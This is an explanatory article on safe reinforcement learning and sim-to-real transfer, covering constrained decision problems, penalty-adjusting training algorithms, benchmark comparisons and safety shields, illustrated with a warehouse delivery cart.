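# Safe exploration and constraint-satisfying data in simulation, and their transfer to real tasks

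## The problem: safe in simulation, unsafe in reality

Reinforcement learning trains machines to act by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. Over many such steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so that the policy collects more reward. The policy is usually a neural network. On a physical machine, some errors during training break equipment or injure people. Engineers therefore do much of the training in a simulator, where a crash causes no physical harm, and then move the policy to the real machine. But a policy that stays within its safety limit in the simulator can exceed the same limit on the machine.

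The example here is a delivery cart in a warehouse. Its state is its position, its speed, and the distances its sensors report to shelves and people, and its actions are steering and throttle commands. The cart earns reward when it reaches the loading bay, and each collision adds 1 to a separate number, the cost. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would then have to decide how many deliveries offset one collision, and a fast enough cart could make up for its crashes with extra deliveries. With a separate cost, the designer can state directly how much harm is tolerable and use the reward only to describe the task.

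### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $T$ (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next), a reward, a cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and a distribution of starting states. One run of a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs, and from it two totals:

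$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t,\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^t\, c_t .$$

$G$ is the reward return and $C$ the cost return. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are at least 0 and below 1, and they shrink the weight of later steps. With $J(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected values of $G$ and $C$ over the runs that the policy might produce, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le \ell ,$$

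where $\ell$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe when it satisfies the inequality, and as unsafe otherwise.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, partly because of discounting. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 and one at step 500 for less than 0.01, so a cart that crashes late looks safer than one that crashes early. The expectation matters more, because it averages over runs. Without discounting, a cart that hits one shelf in every run has an average cost of exactly 1, and so does a cart that finishes 99 runs out of 100 without a collision but hits something 100 times in the remaining run. If the limit is 1, both carts meet it.

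Other forms of constraint distinguish between these carts. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven forms, and the table applies four of them to three imaginary carts.

| Costs over 100 typical runs | Average cost at most 1 | Collision in at most 5% of runs | Cost at most 1 in every run | No collision at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
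| 99 runs at 0, one at 100 | met | met | broken | broken |
| all runs at 1 | met | broken | met | broken |
| 96 runs at 0, four at 50 | broken | met | broken | broken |

The 5% column is a joint chance constraint, a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong at any point in a run. Neither this limit nor the limit on the average implies the other, as the last two rows show. However, the probability of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number of collisions, so a designer who wants collisions in at most 5% of runs can cap the expected (undiscounted) number at 0.05. This cap can be stricter than necessary. It would reject the first cart in the table, which crashes in only 1% of its runs but averages one collision per run.

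A limit on the total cost of each individual run is also equivalent to a limit at each step. The agent carries a remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $\ell$ and changes by $\eta_{t+1}=(\eta_t-c_t)/\gamma_c$, and it must never incur a cost larger than what remains. Without discounting, a cart with a budget of 1 may hit one shelf, which uses up the budget.

Most algorithms still target the average. The cost return has the same mathematical form as the reward return, so methods for estimating and improving one also work for the other. Stricter constraints also usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. The chance constraint is harder to optimise directly, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extended a policy-learning method to cover it and ran policies trained in simulation on a humanoid robot and a small drone.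 The paper acknowledges that the version used on these robots does not meet all the assumptions of its theory. When a paper reports a "safe" policy, it is worth first checking which of these constraints the policy satisfied.

### Three things called safe

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different goals, safety during training and safety in deployment, and a system can meet one without the other. A cart may crash a thousand times while it learns and end with a policy that never crashes. Another cart, driving slowly under a cautious override, may train without a single collision and still crash once somebody removes the override.

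In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the robotics researcher Puze Liu distinguishes safe exploration from safe policy learning. Safe exploration means satisfying a constraint at every step of training. It makes training on a real robot possible, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge about the constraints, the dynamics or a backup policy. Safe policy learning means ending training with a policy whose expected cost is within a limit. It requires less knowledge and applies to more tasks, but it is sensitive to differences between the situations in training and those in use, such as the differences between a simulator and the real world.

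Recorded data can also be safe or unsafe. In online learning, the agent interacts with its environment while it learns. In offline learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each holding a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state, and never interacts with the environment. Wachi and colleagues therefore class offline algorithms as inherently safe during training. But collecting the data may have involved crashes. Even if the data contains no collisions, the learned policy may still cause them, because it may choose actions that the data does not contain, and data without crashes provides little information about where crashes happen.

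### Why practise safety where nothing can break

Inside a simulator, the cart can drive into a simulated worker at full speed and nobody is hurt. An agent can therefore learn from the consequences of bad actions without harming anyone, which is one of the two main reasons to simulate. The other is speed. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. A real cart making ten decisions a second would need about 230 days of continuous driving to take as many steps.

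Simulated collisions are harmless, but a limit on them matters because the resulting policy or data will be used outside the simulator. A policy trained only to maximise reward learns to avoid shelves only to the extent that crashes waste time, and it will drive the same way in the real warehouse. Its trajectories are also a poor source for offline learning if the aim is to imitate careful driving, although some recorded crashes may help to mark out the danger. An engineer who wants the cart to keep learning in the real warehouse also needs a cautious policy for it to start from and fall back on. During simulated training, the agent may still break the limit as often as is useful, provided that the training produces the right data or policy.

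### The gap between two environments

The source domain, here the simulator, supplies the data or the policy, and the target domain, here the real warehouse, is where the policy has to work. In Tangri and Calliess's formulation, the two domains have the same states, actions, rewards and costs, and differ only in their dynamics and starting states. A tilde marks the simulated quantities. Training establishes that $\tilde J_C(\pi)\le\ell$, but this does not imply $J_C(\pi)\le\ell$, which safety requires.

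How far apart can the two be? If the starting states agree, a standard bound gives

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\tilde J_C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma_c\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)^2}\,\varepsilon_T(\pi),$$

where $\varepsilon_T(\pi)$ measures how much the simulated and real next-state probabilities differ, on average, over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Take $\gamma_c=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, so that the largest possible cost return is 100. An error of 0.01 per step then allows the real cost return to exceed the simulated one by 99. To keep the possible excess below 1, the error has to be about one in ten thousand. This is a worst case, and a harsh measure besides, since two deterministic models whose predictions differ by a millimetre count as having no overlap at all. Most modelling errors do far less damage. Still, an engineer who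 knows only that the simulator is "fairly accurate" can conclude almost nothing about safety from it.

The causes are mostly ordinary. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists them most fully, and nearly all of them apply to the cart.

Friction is the easiest difference between simulation and reality to quantify. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a cart braking from 2 metres per second stops in about 0.34 metres. On a dusty warehouse floor with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs about 0.68 metres. A policy that learned to brake half a metre before a shelf would therefore stop in time in the simulator but hit the shelf in the warehouse. Masses and inertias cause the same problem because they are hard to measure and can change over time.

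Delays also increase the cart's stopping distance. Many simulators model motors as delivering the commanded torque instantly, but real motors lag, as do their controllers and communication links. If the brake command takes a tenth of a second longer to act than it did in training, the cart travels another 20 centimetres before it starts to brake.

Contact is hard to compute even with the right parameters. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, while simulators replace them with points, springs and simplified friction laws to save time. These simplifications matter more for a robot hand than for a cart that should touch nothing, but even the cart's recorded cost can be wrong, because simulators often check for collisions only at discrete moments and between simplified shapes. A simulated cart may graze a protruding bracket and still record a cost of 0. The assumption that simulation and reality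 share one cost function is then false too.

Simulated sensor noise is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, but real sensor noise is less regular. A real depth camera is noisier at longer range and on some surfaces, and it leaves holes at the edges of objects, where a cart most needs accurate readings. Simulators also omit some physics, such as wear, temperature, or the drop in battery voltage that reduces motor torque. Protective measures add to the mismatch, since engineers commonly give real robots virtual walls or an automatic slow stop when communication fails, but rarely simulate either.

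Feedback makes each of these worse. The cart brakes late, ends up closer to the shelf than it ever was in training, and has to choose its next action in a state it learned nothing about. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-controlled grasping with a robot hand, lists such unfamiliar states as a separate gap, alongside perception, actuators and contact. Optimisation also contributes, because a learning algorithm searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator, which can include exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Where caution slows the task, the algorithm will tend to use up the whole cost limit and leave no margin for error.

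Data recorded in simulation has the same problems. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), shortcuts in simulation can produce trajectories that look plausible but don't match how a real robot would move. A simulated run with no constraint violations shows that the actions were safe under the simulator's dynamics, but the same commands might be unsafe in the warehouse. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses, which helps to show whether the dynamics are at fault before anyone tries to fix them.

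Policies that meet a safety limit in simulation can exceed it on real machines. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot purely in simulation, then ran five real trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation, the common practice of training across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, though the number of trials was small. Liu reports a drop in task performance for a robot that plays air hockey. It scored in 86% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones, though it struck the puck about as fast as before. After about 24 hours of practice on the real table, its success rate rose to 71%. These results show how much performance a policy can lose in transfer, but they don't show that the robot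 became dangerous, because they measure success rather than cost.

The simulator still doesn't have to be perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how one policy performs in them. A policy that keeps a robot a metre away from every shelf can be safe both in a very inaccurate simulator and in the real warehouse. For safety, an error in the simulated cost matters only when the real cost is higher.

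### From an old worry to a research programme

This worry predates the current reliance on simulators. Early algorithms with guarantees on exploration tended to assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. They proposed an algorithm that restricts exploration to policies with a safety guarantee, and tested it on simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

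*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought safe exploration to a wider public by including it among its problems. The paper observed that common exploration methods pick random actions or assume the best about untried ones, so they do nothing to avoid danger. Engineers could hard-code an escape manoeuvre for a robot helicopter that flies too low, but they could not hard-code a response to every way an agent running a power grid might fail. The paper suggested, among other things, letting the agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in reality, though it said some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

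In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which helps explain why constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) are now so widely used. They also expected training to shift from simulators to the real world, because some things, such as human behaviour, are so hard to simulate. That shift has mostly not happened for high-stakes systems. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess still described policies for such systems as rarely trained where they will be used.

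Training usually begins in the simulator, where an agent learns to keep its safety cost under a limit, sometimes with a component that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. The resulting trajectories can then serve as a fixed dataset for an offline algorithm, which has to allow for simulated transitions that the real dynamics would not produce. Alternatively, the policy itself can run directly on the real system if its training covered enough variation, or serve as a cautious starting point for further learning there. In either case, someone has to decide whether to let a new policy act on the real system, preferably using evidence gathered beforehand.

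## Training an agent to keep costs under a limit

Without a cost limit, training in a simulator repeats three steps. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of trajectories. The algorithm estimates which actions led to more reward than the policy usually earns from the same state, then adjusts the network's weights to make those actions slightly more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in most of the experiments below, also discourages large changes to the policy in a single round.

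With a cost limit, the algorithm also estimates future cost, usually with a second network. After each batch, it could move the weights in a direction that raises reward or one that lowers cost, and these often conflict. For example, a warehouse cart delivers faster if it cuts close to the shelves. The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost outside a safe zone. The robot incurred enormous costs with a penalty of 1, while a penalty of 5 made it avoid cost but never learn to earn any reward.

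### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods find the penalty as training goes on. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-\ell\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

which is the expected reward return minus a multiplier $\lambda$ times the excess of the expected cost return over the limit. The algorithm changes the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and changes the multiplier to decrease it. In round $k$ it runs the policy $\pi_k$, averages the cost of the runs to get an estimate $\hat J_C(\pi_k)$, and sets

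$$\lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_{k-1}+K_I\,(\hat J_C(\pi_k)-\ell)\bigr),$$

where $K_I$ is a step size. It then improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda_k$ times cost. The multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it. If training settles, either the cost sits exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero and the limit makes no difference.

But training may not settle. Suppose the cart's cost is the number of time steps it spends too close to a shelf, and the limit is 25 per run. Suppose also that each round of learning from reward adds 10 to the average cost, each unit of the multiplier subtracts 10, and $K_I=0.1$. A multiplier of 1 would then hold the cost steady. The first pair of columns in the table shows the results when the cart starts with a cost of 5 and a multiplier of 0.

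| Round | Cost, plain update | $\lambda$ | Cost, proportional term added | $\lambda$ | Cost, derivative term added too | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 27.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 25 | 2 | 25 | 1 | 27.5 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
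| 8 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 9 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |

Under the plain update, the multiplier stays at 0 until the cost passes the limit. By round 6 the cost is back at 25, but the multiplier is still 2, so the cost keeps falling. By the time the cost rises back to 25, the multiplier has dropped to 0 and the cost overshoots again. In this example the cycle repeats forever. A smaller step size makes the overshoot worse because the multiplier rises more slowly. With $K_I=0.025$, the cost would peak at about 46.

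Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The plain update responds only to the accumulated sum of past errors, which engineers call integral control and which tends to oscillate. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the present error and a derivative term for its rate of change. Applied to the multiplier, this gives

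$$\lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\bigr),$$

where $\Delta_k=\hat J_C(\pi_k)-\ell$ is the present excess, $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ is the running sum, and $\partial_k=\max(0,\hat J_C(\pi_k)-\hat J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost. Decreases count as zero, so the derivative term never works against a falling cost.

With $K_P=0.1$, the multiplier jumps to 2 as soon as the cart exceeds the limit, then drops back to 1 once the excess is gone. A derivative term with $K_D=0.05$ acts one round earlier, when the cost is at the limit and still climbing. This cuts the peak excess from 10 to 5, but the cost takes longer to settle. Real policies respond much less predictably than this cart, and cost estimates are noisy, so the controller needs tuning.

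Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation with the plain update in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. A large $K_I$ suppressed this, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of step sizes in all four environments of their robustness study while keeping reward high.

Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In *CRAX*, a benchmark with far more training per run, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that PID control violated the limit less during training than the plain method on every task where either violated it. PID control seems worth trying where violations during training matter, but it doesn't reliably give a better final policy.

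### Predicting the cost of the next policy

A Lagrangian method responds to costs that have already occurred. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, estimates the cost of a new policy before adopting it. All the available data comes from the current policy, so CPO considers only new policies that are similar enough for the estimate to be credible. Its update is

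$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma_c}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\le\ell,\\ &\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .\end{aligned}$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more reward return the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy than from following the current policy from the start. $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages are over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. The last line keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, below a small number $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

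The estimate can still be wrong, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the error has a limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma_c\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma_c)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The theorem therefore bounds the size of a violation and does not exclude one, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO in the same terms. The bound is also loose. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma_c=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, although a cart whose cost is at most 1 per step cannot have a cost return above 100. To push the permitted excess below 1, $\delta$ would have to be about half a millionth, and learning would be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues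 also derived an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was, but they rejected it for practical use because its steps are too small.

In practice CPO departs further from the theorem. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights near the current policy, solves that problem, and shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. The first experiments were still encouraging. CPO calculates a new multiplier from scratch in each round, so it doesn't have to correct an old value gradually, and with the simplest robots the cost followed the limit almost exactly. A Lagrangian method on the four-legged robot looked safe until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier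 could adjust.

### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimisation (*CRPO*), which uses no multiplier. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost and compares it with the limit plus a small tolerance $\eta$. If the cost is within that threshold, the algorithm takes one ordinary step towards higher reward and ignores cost. Otherwise it takes one step towards lower cost and ignores reward. When there are several constraints, this step lowers the cost for any one that the policy violates.

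Suppose a reward step adds 10 to the cart's cost, a cost step removes 10, and the tolerance is zero. The cost then runs 5, 15, 25, 35, 25, 35 and so on, exceeding the limit every second round once it reaches 35. CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from the rounds that passed the check, so it would never return one with a cost of 35. A user who keeps the last policy instead could end up with one that exceeds the limit.

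Xu and colleagues proved that after $T$ updates both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many updates. For the Lagrangian method they compare it with, the bound on excess cost shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$, so the same improvement takes ten thousand times as many updates.

The simplest version of this theorem assumes a separate parameter for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. For a two-layer neural network, the bound includes an extra error term inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term takes a network 256 times as wide. CRPO brought costs under their limits sooner than a Lagrangian method on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm.

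### The simulated tasks

Most comparisons of these algorithms use a few simulators. In Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, a robot moves around a cluttered arena. The robot can be a point-like body, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker, and it must reach a series of goals, press highlighted buttons or push a box to a target. By default it incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard, knocking a fragile vase, touching a pillar, pressing the wrong button or hitting a moving object. The hazards are circles on the floor that do not slow the robot down, so the shortest route to a goal often runs through one. The layout changes at the start of every run so that an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

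*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this design and also includes running tasks, in which a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym uses a different physics engine, and its agents have bodies such as balls, cars and drones. Its typical tasks reward an agent for moving down a corridor or around a circle, with a cost for crossing a boundary or, in some tasks, for going too fast. MetaDrive is a driving simulator that generates road layouts automatically. A car earns reward for progress along its route and incurs cost when it leaves the road or hits a vehicle or obstacle.

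CRAX adds some less familiar constraints. A humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, and a two-legged walker must place its feet between hazards. CRAX's main advantage is speed, because both the simulation and the learning run on a graphics processor. On three tasks found in both benchmarks, Tomilin and colleagues measured peaks of about 340,000 to a million steps per second, compared with 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. All their experiments together took two weeks, and they estimate that the same work would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

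### How the algorithms compare

CPO did poorly at limiting cost in the first large comparison, in which Ray and colleagues trained agents in 18 Safety Gym environments. Relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, CPO earned 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess cost. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier cut the excess to under 3% but earned only 24% of the reward. Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor performance surprising, and one of them, Joshua Achiam, had led the work on CPO. The comparison used three training runs per environment, and reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs.

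Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They used ten runs per task, each of 500 million steps, and set a limit of 25 on the average undiscounted cost. The table combines their results over all 24 pairs of task and difficulty level.

| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Tasks with cost below 25 | Tasks with the best safe reward | Highest average cost on any task |
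|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 | 1,244.7 |
| PPO-Cost | subtracts it from reward | 12 | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 | 480.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts a multiplier by PID control | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations and lowers it otherwise | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | restricts updates to a trust region | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
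| CRPO | switches between reward and cost | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |

The count of safe tasks makes some algorithms look worse than they are. All five of PPO-PID's failures were within 1.5 of the limit, and seven of CRPO's ten were within 1.3. Training with a limit slightly below the real one could probably fix most of these. The large failures came from the methods in which the measured cost doesn't reliably determine how strongly training pushes the agent to reduce it.

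PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method here but gave up a lot of reward, the same pattern the Lagrangian methods showed in 2019. On the hardest version of the goal-reaching task it earned 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and also stayed within the limit. The settings may explain some of this gap. On the box-pushing task, restricting PPO's policy changes more tightly raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS, while costs stayed near the limit. A ranking of algorithms at one setting is therefore weak evidence about which to use on a new task.

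Every method that Tomilin and colleagues tried earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit when it received camera images instead of direct sensor readings. With images, even plain PPO learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks. Results from agents that receive exact positions or simulated laser scans may therefore not carry over to robots that depend mainly on a camera.

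*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) presents an algorithm that addresses the early part of training, when the agent doesn't yet know what is dangerous. Each round first computes a target that is closer to meeting the constraints, even if a neural network can't represent it exactly, and then trains the network to imitate that target. The paper proves that this class of methods converges to the safe set, though the agent may still violate constraints before then. It reports results equal to or better than those of highly tuned baselines.

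### Violations before training ends

All these algorithms can break the limit while they learn, and some do so often, which is an obvious objection to calling the process safe exploration. OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) described the aim as agents that respect constraints during training, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that much of the later benchmark work compares only the reward and cost of the final policy.

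Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. It counts every unsafe event but, as they acknowledge, can hide oscillation. For example, the cart's cycle under the plain update averages a cost of exactly 25, although two rounds in every six are over the limit. Tomilin and colleagues instead average only the excess over the limit and divide it by the limit, which gives about 0.13 for the cart.

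By this measure, P3O, which won the most tasks in CRAX, was the worst of the four algorithms examined on all but one of the tasks at the easiest level. When it trained a humanoid to run under a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also broke the limit on that task during training, but a table of final results would not show this because their final policies met it.

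Violations in simulation matter only if they affect what the engineer takes out of the simulator. If the engineer keeps only the final policy, earlier violations are irrelevant, but it still matters when training stops. Stopping the cart's plain Lagrangian training at a random point in the cycle gives a one in three chance of keeping a policy that breaks the limit. Fresh test runs of the chosen policy would show whether it does.

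A log of the whole training process is a bad source of examples for an algorithm that imitates its data, because the log includes the unsafe early policies and every later overshoot of the limit. An engineer can instead record new runs from the final policy, but a limit on average cost still leaves some runs with very high costs. On a car navigation task in *Saute RL*, runs collected while a Lagrangian method was training had an average cost of about 17, but one in ten had a cost of 51 or more.

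Since the simulator records the cost of every run, the engineer can delete those above the limit. The remaining runs all have recorded costs within the limit, but some may come from a reckless policy that happened to miss the shelves. Deleting runs also discards crashes that help show where the danger is. These are worth keeping if each transition retains its cost label.

The objection is strongest when the agent keeps learning on a physical machine with the same algorithm. Each overshoot of the cost limit is then a real collision, and raising the multiplier in the next round is too late to prevent it. Preventing it requires checking each action before the machine carries it out.

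## Blocking unsafe actions and staying where safety is known

A shield, also called a safety filter or safety layer, sits between the policy and the machine and replaces any proposed action that it predicts is unsafe. Unlike a Lagrangian method, it covers every step from the start of training. But it usually needs a description of the states to avoid and a model that predicts what each action will do.

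### One step through a shield

At each step the policy proposes an action $a_t^{\text{prop}}$. A model $\hat f$ of the dynamics predicts where each possible action would lead, the shield finds the permitted action closest to the proposal, and the machine carries it out. As an optimisation problem, this is

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a}\;\bigl\|a-a_t^{\text{prop}}\bigr\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat f(s_t,a)\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{ok}},$$

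where $\mathcal{S}_{\text{ok}}$ is the set of states that the machine may enter. If the proposal is already permitted, it passes through unchanged.

Choosing $\mathcal{S}_{\text{ok}}$ is the difficult part, because some collision-free states already make a collision unavoidable. A cart moving at 2 metres per second, 20 centimetres from a shelf, hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, where the constraints hold now, from the feasible set, where they will continue to hold under the current policy. Reachability analysis, a control-theory method that *CrossSafe* (2026) builds on, computes what the best possible policy could still achieve from each state. The shield has to act before the machine reaches a state where even that policy would eventually fail.

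### A braking example

A common way to describe the permitted states is a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The shield permits an action only if

$$\dot h(s,a)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside the set then stays inside, provided that the model is right and a permitted action always exists.

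Suppose the cart is driving straight at a shelf, at distance $d$ and speed $v$. It can brake at up to $b=6$ metres per second squared, roughly what a friction coefficient of 0.6 allows. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Reachability analysis gives the same quantity for this cart, since its best option is to brake as hard as it can. If $a$ is the acceleration, with negative values for braking, then $\dot h=-v-va/b$, and the barrier condition becomes

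$$a\;\le\;b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

The table shows the highest acceleration the shield permits when the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, for two values of $\alpha$. The cart's motor can't accelerate it at more than 2 metres per second squared, so limits above that have no effect.

| Distance to shelf (m) | $h$ (m) | Limit with $\alpha=2$ per second (m/s²) | Limit with $\alpha=10$ per second (m/s²) |
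|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.17 | +1.0 | no effect |
| 1.33 | 1.00 | 0 | no effect |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | −2.0 | no effect |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | −4.0 | no effect |
| 0.53 | 0.20 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

If the policy proposes to accelerate by 1 at a distance of one metre, the shield with $\alpha=2$ brakes by 2 instead. If the policy proposes to brake by 3, the shield does nothing.

On the dusty floor from the earlier example, the cart can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs twice the distance to stop. With $\alpha=10$, the shield lets the cart continue at full speed until it is 53 centimetres from the shelf, and a collision is then certain. With $\alpha=2$, braking starts at 1.33 metres. Even if the policy keeps commanding full speed, the shield never requires braking harder than about 2.3 metres per second squared, which is still possible on the dusty floor. A small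 $\alpha$ therefore leaves room for errors in the model, but it makes the cart drive more slowly near shelves. The engineer can't work out from the formula how small $\alpha$ has to be, because that depends on how wrong the model is.

The formula also assumes the shield acts continuously. A cart that makes ten decisions a second travels up to 20 centimetres between decisions, so a practical shield has to check the whole interval or keep an extra margin.

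### Shields for more complicated machines

The cart example takes one line of algebra, but exact reachability calculations become impractical as the number of state variables grows. One option is to do the heavy computation in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) compute the feasible pairs of state and action offline with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead under constraints. During training and deployment, the shield projects each proposed action onto this stored set. They report safe exploration and stable learning on a physical test rig, but the rig has a single degree of freedom, so the result gives little indication of how well the method would work on a robot arm.

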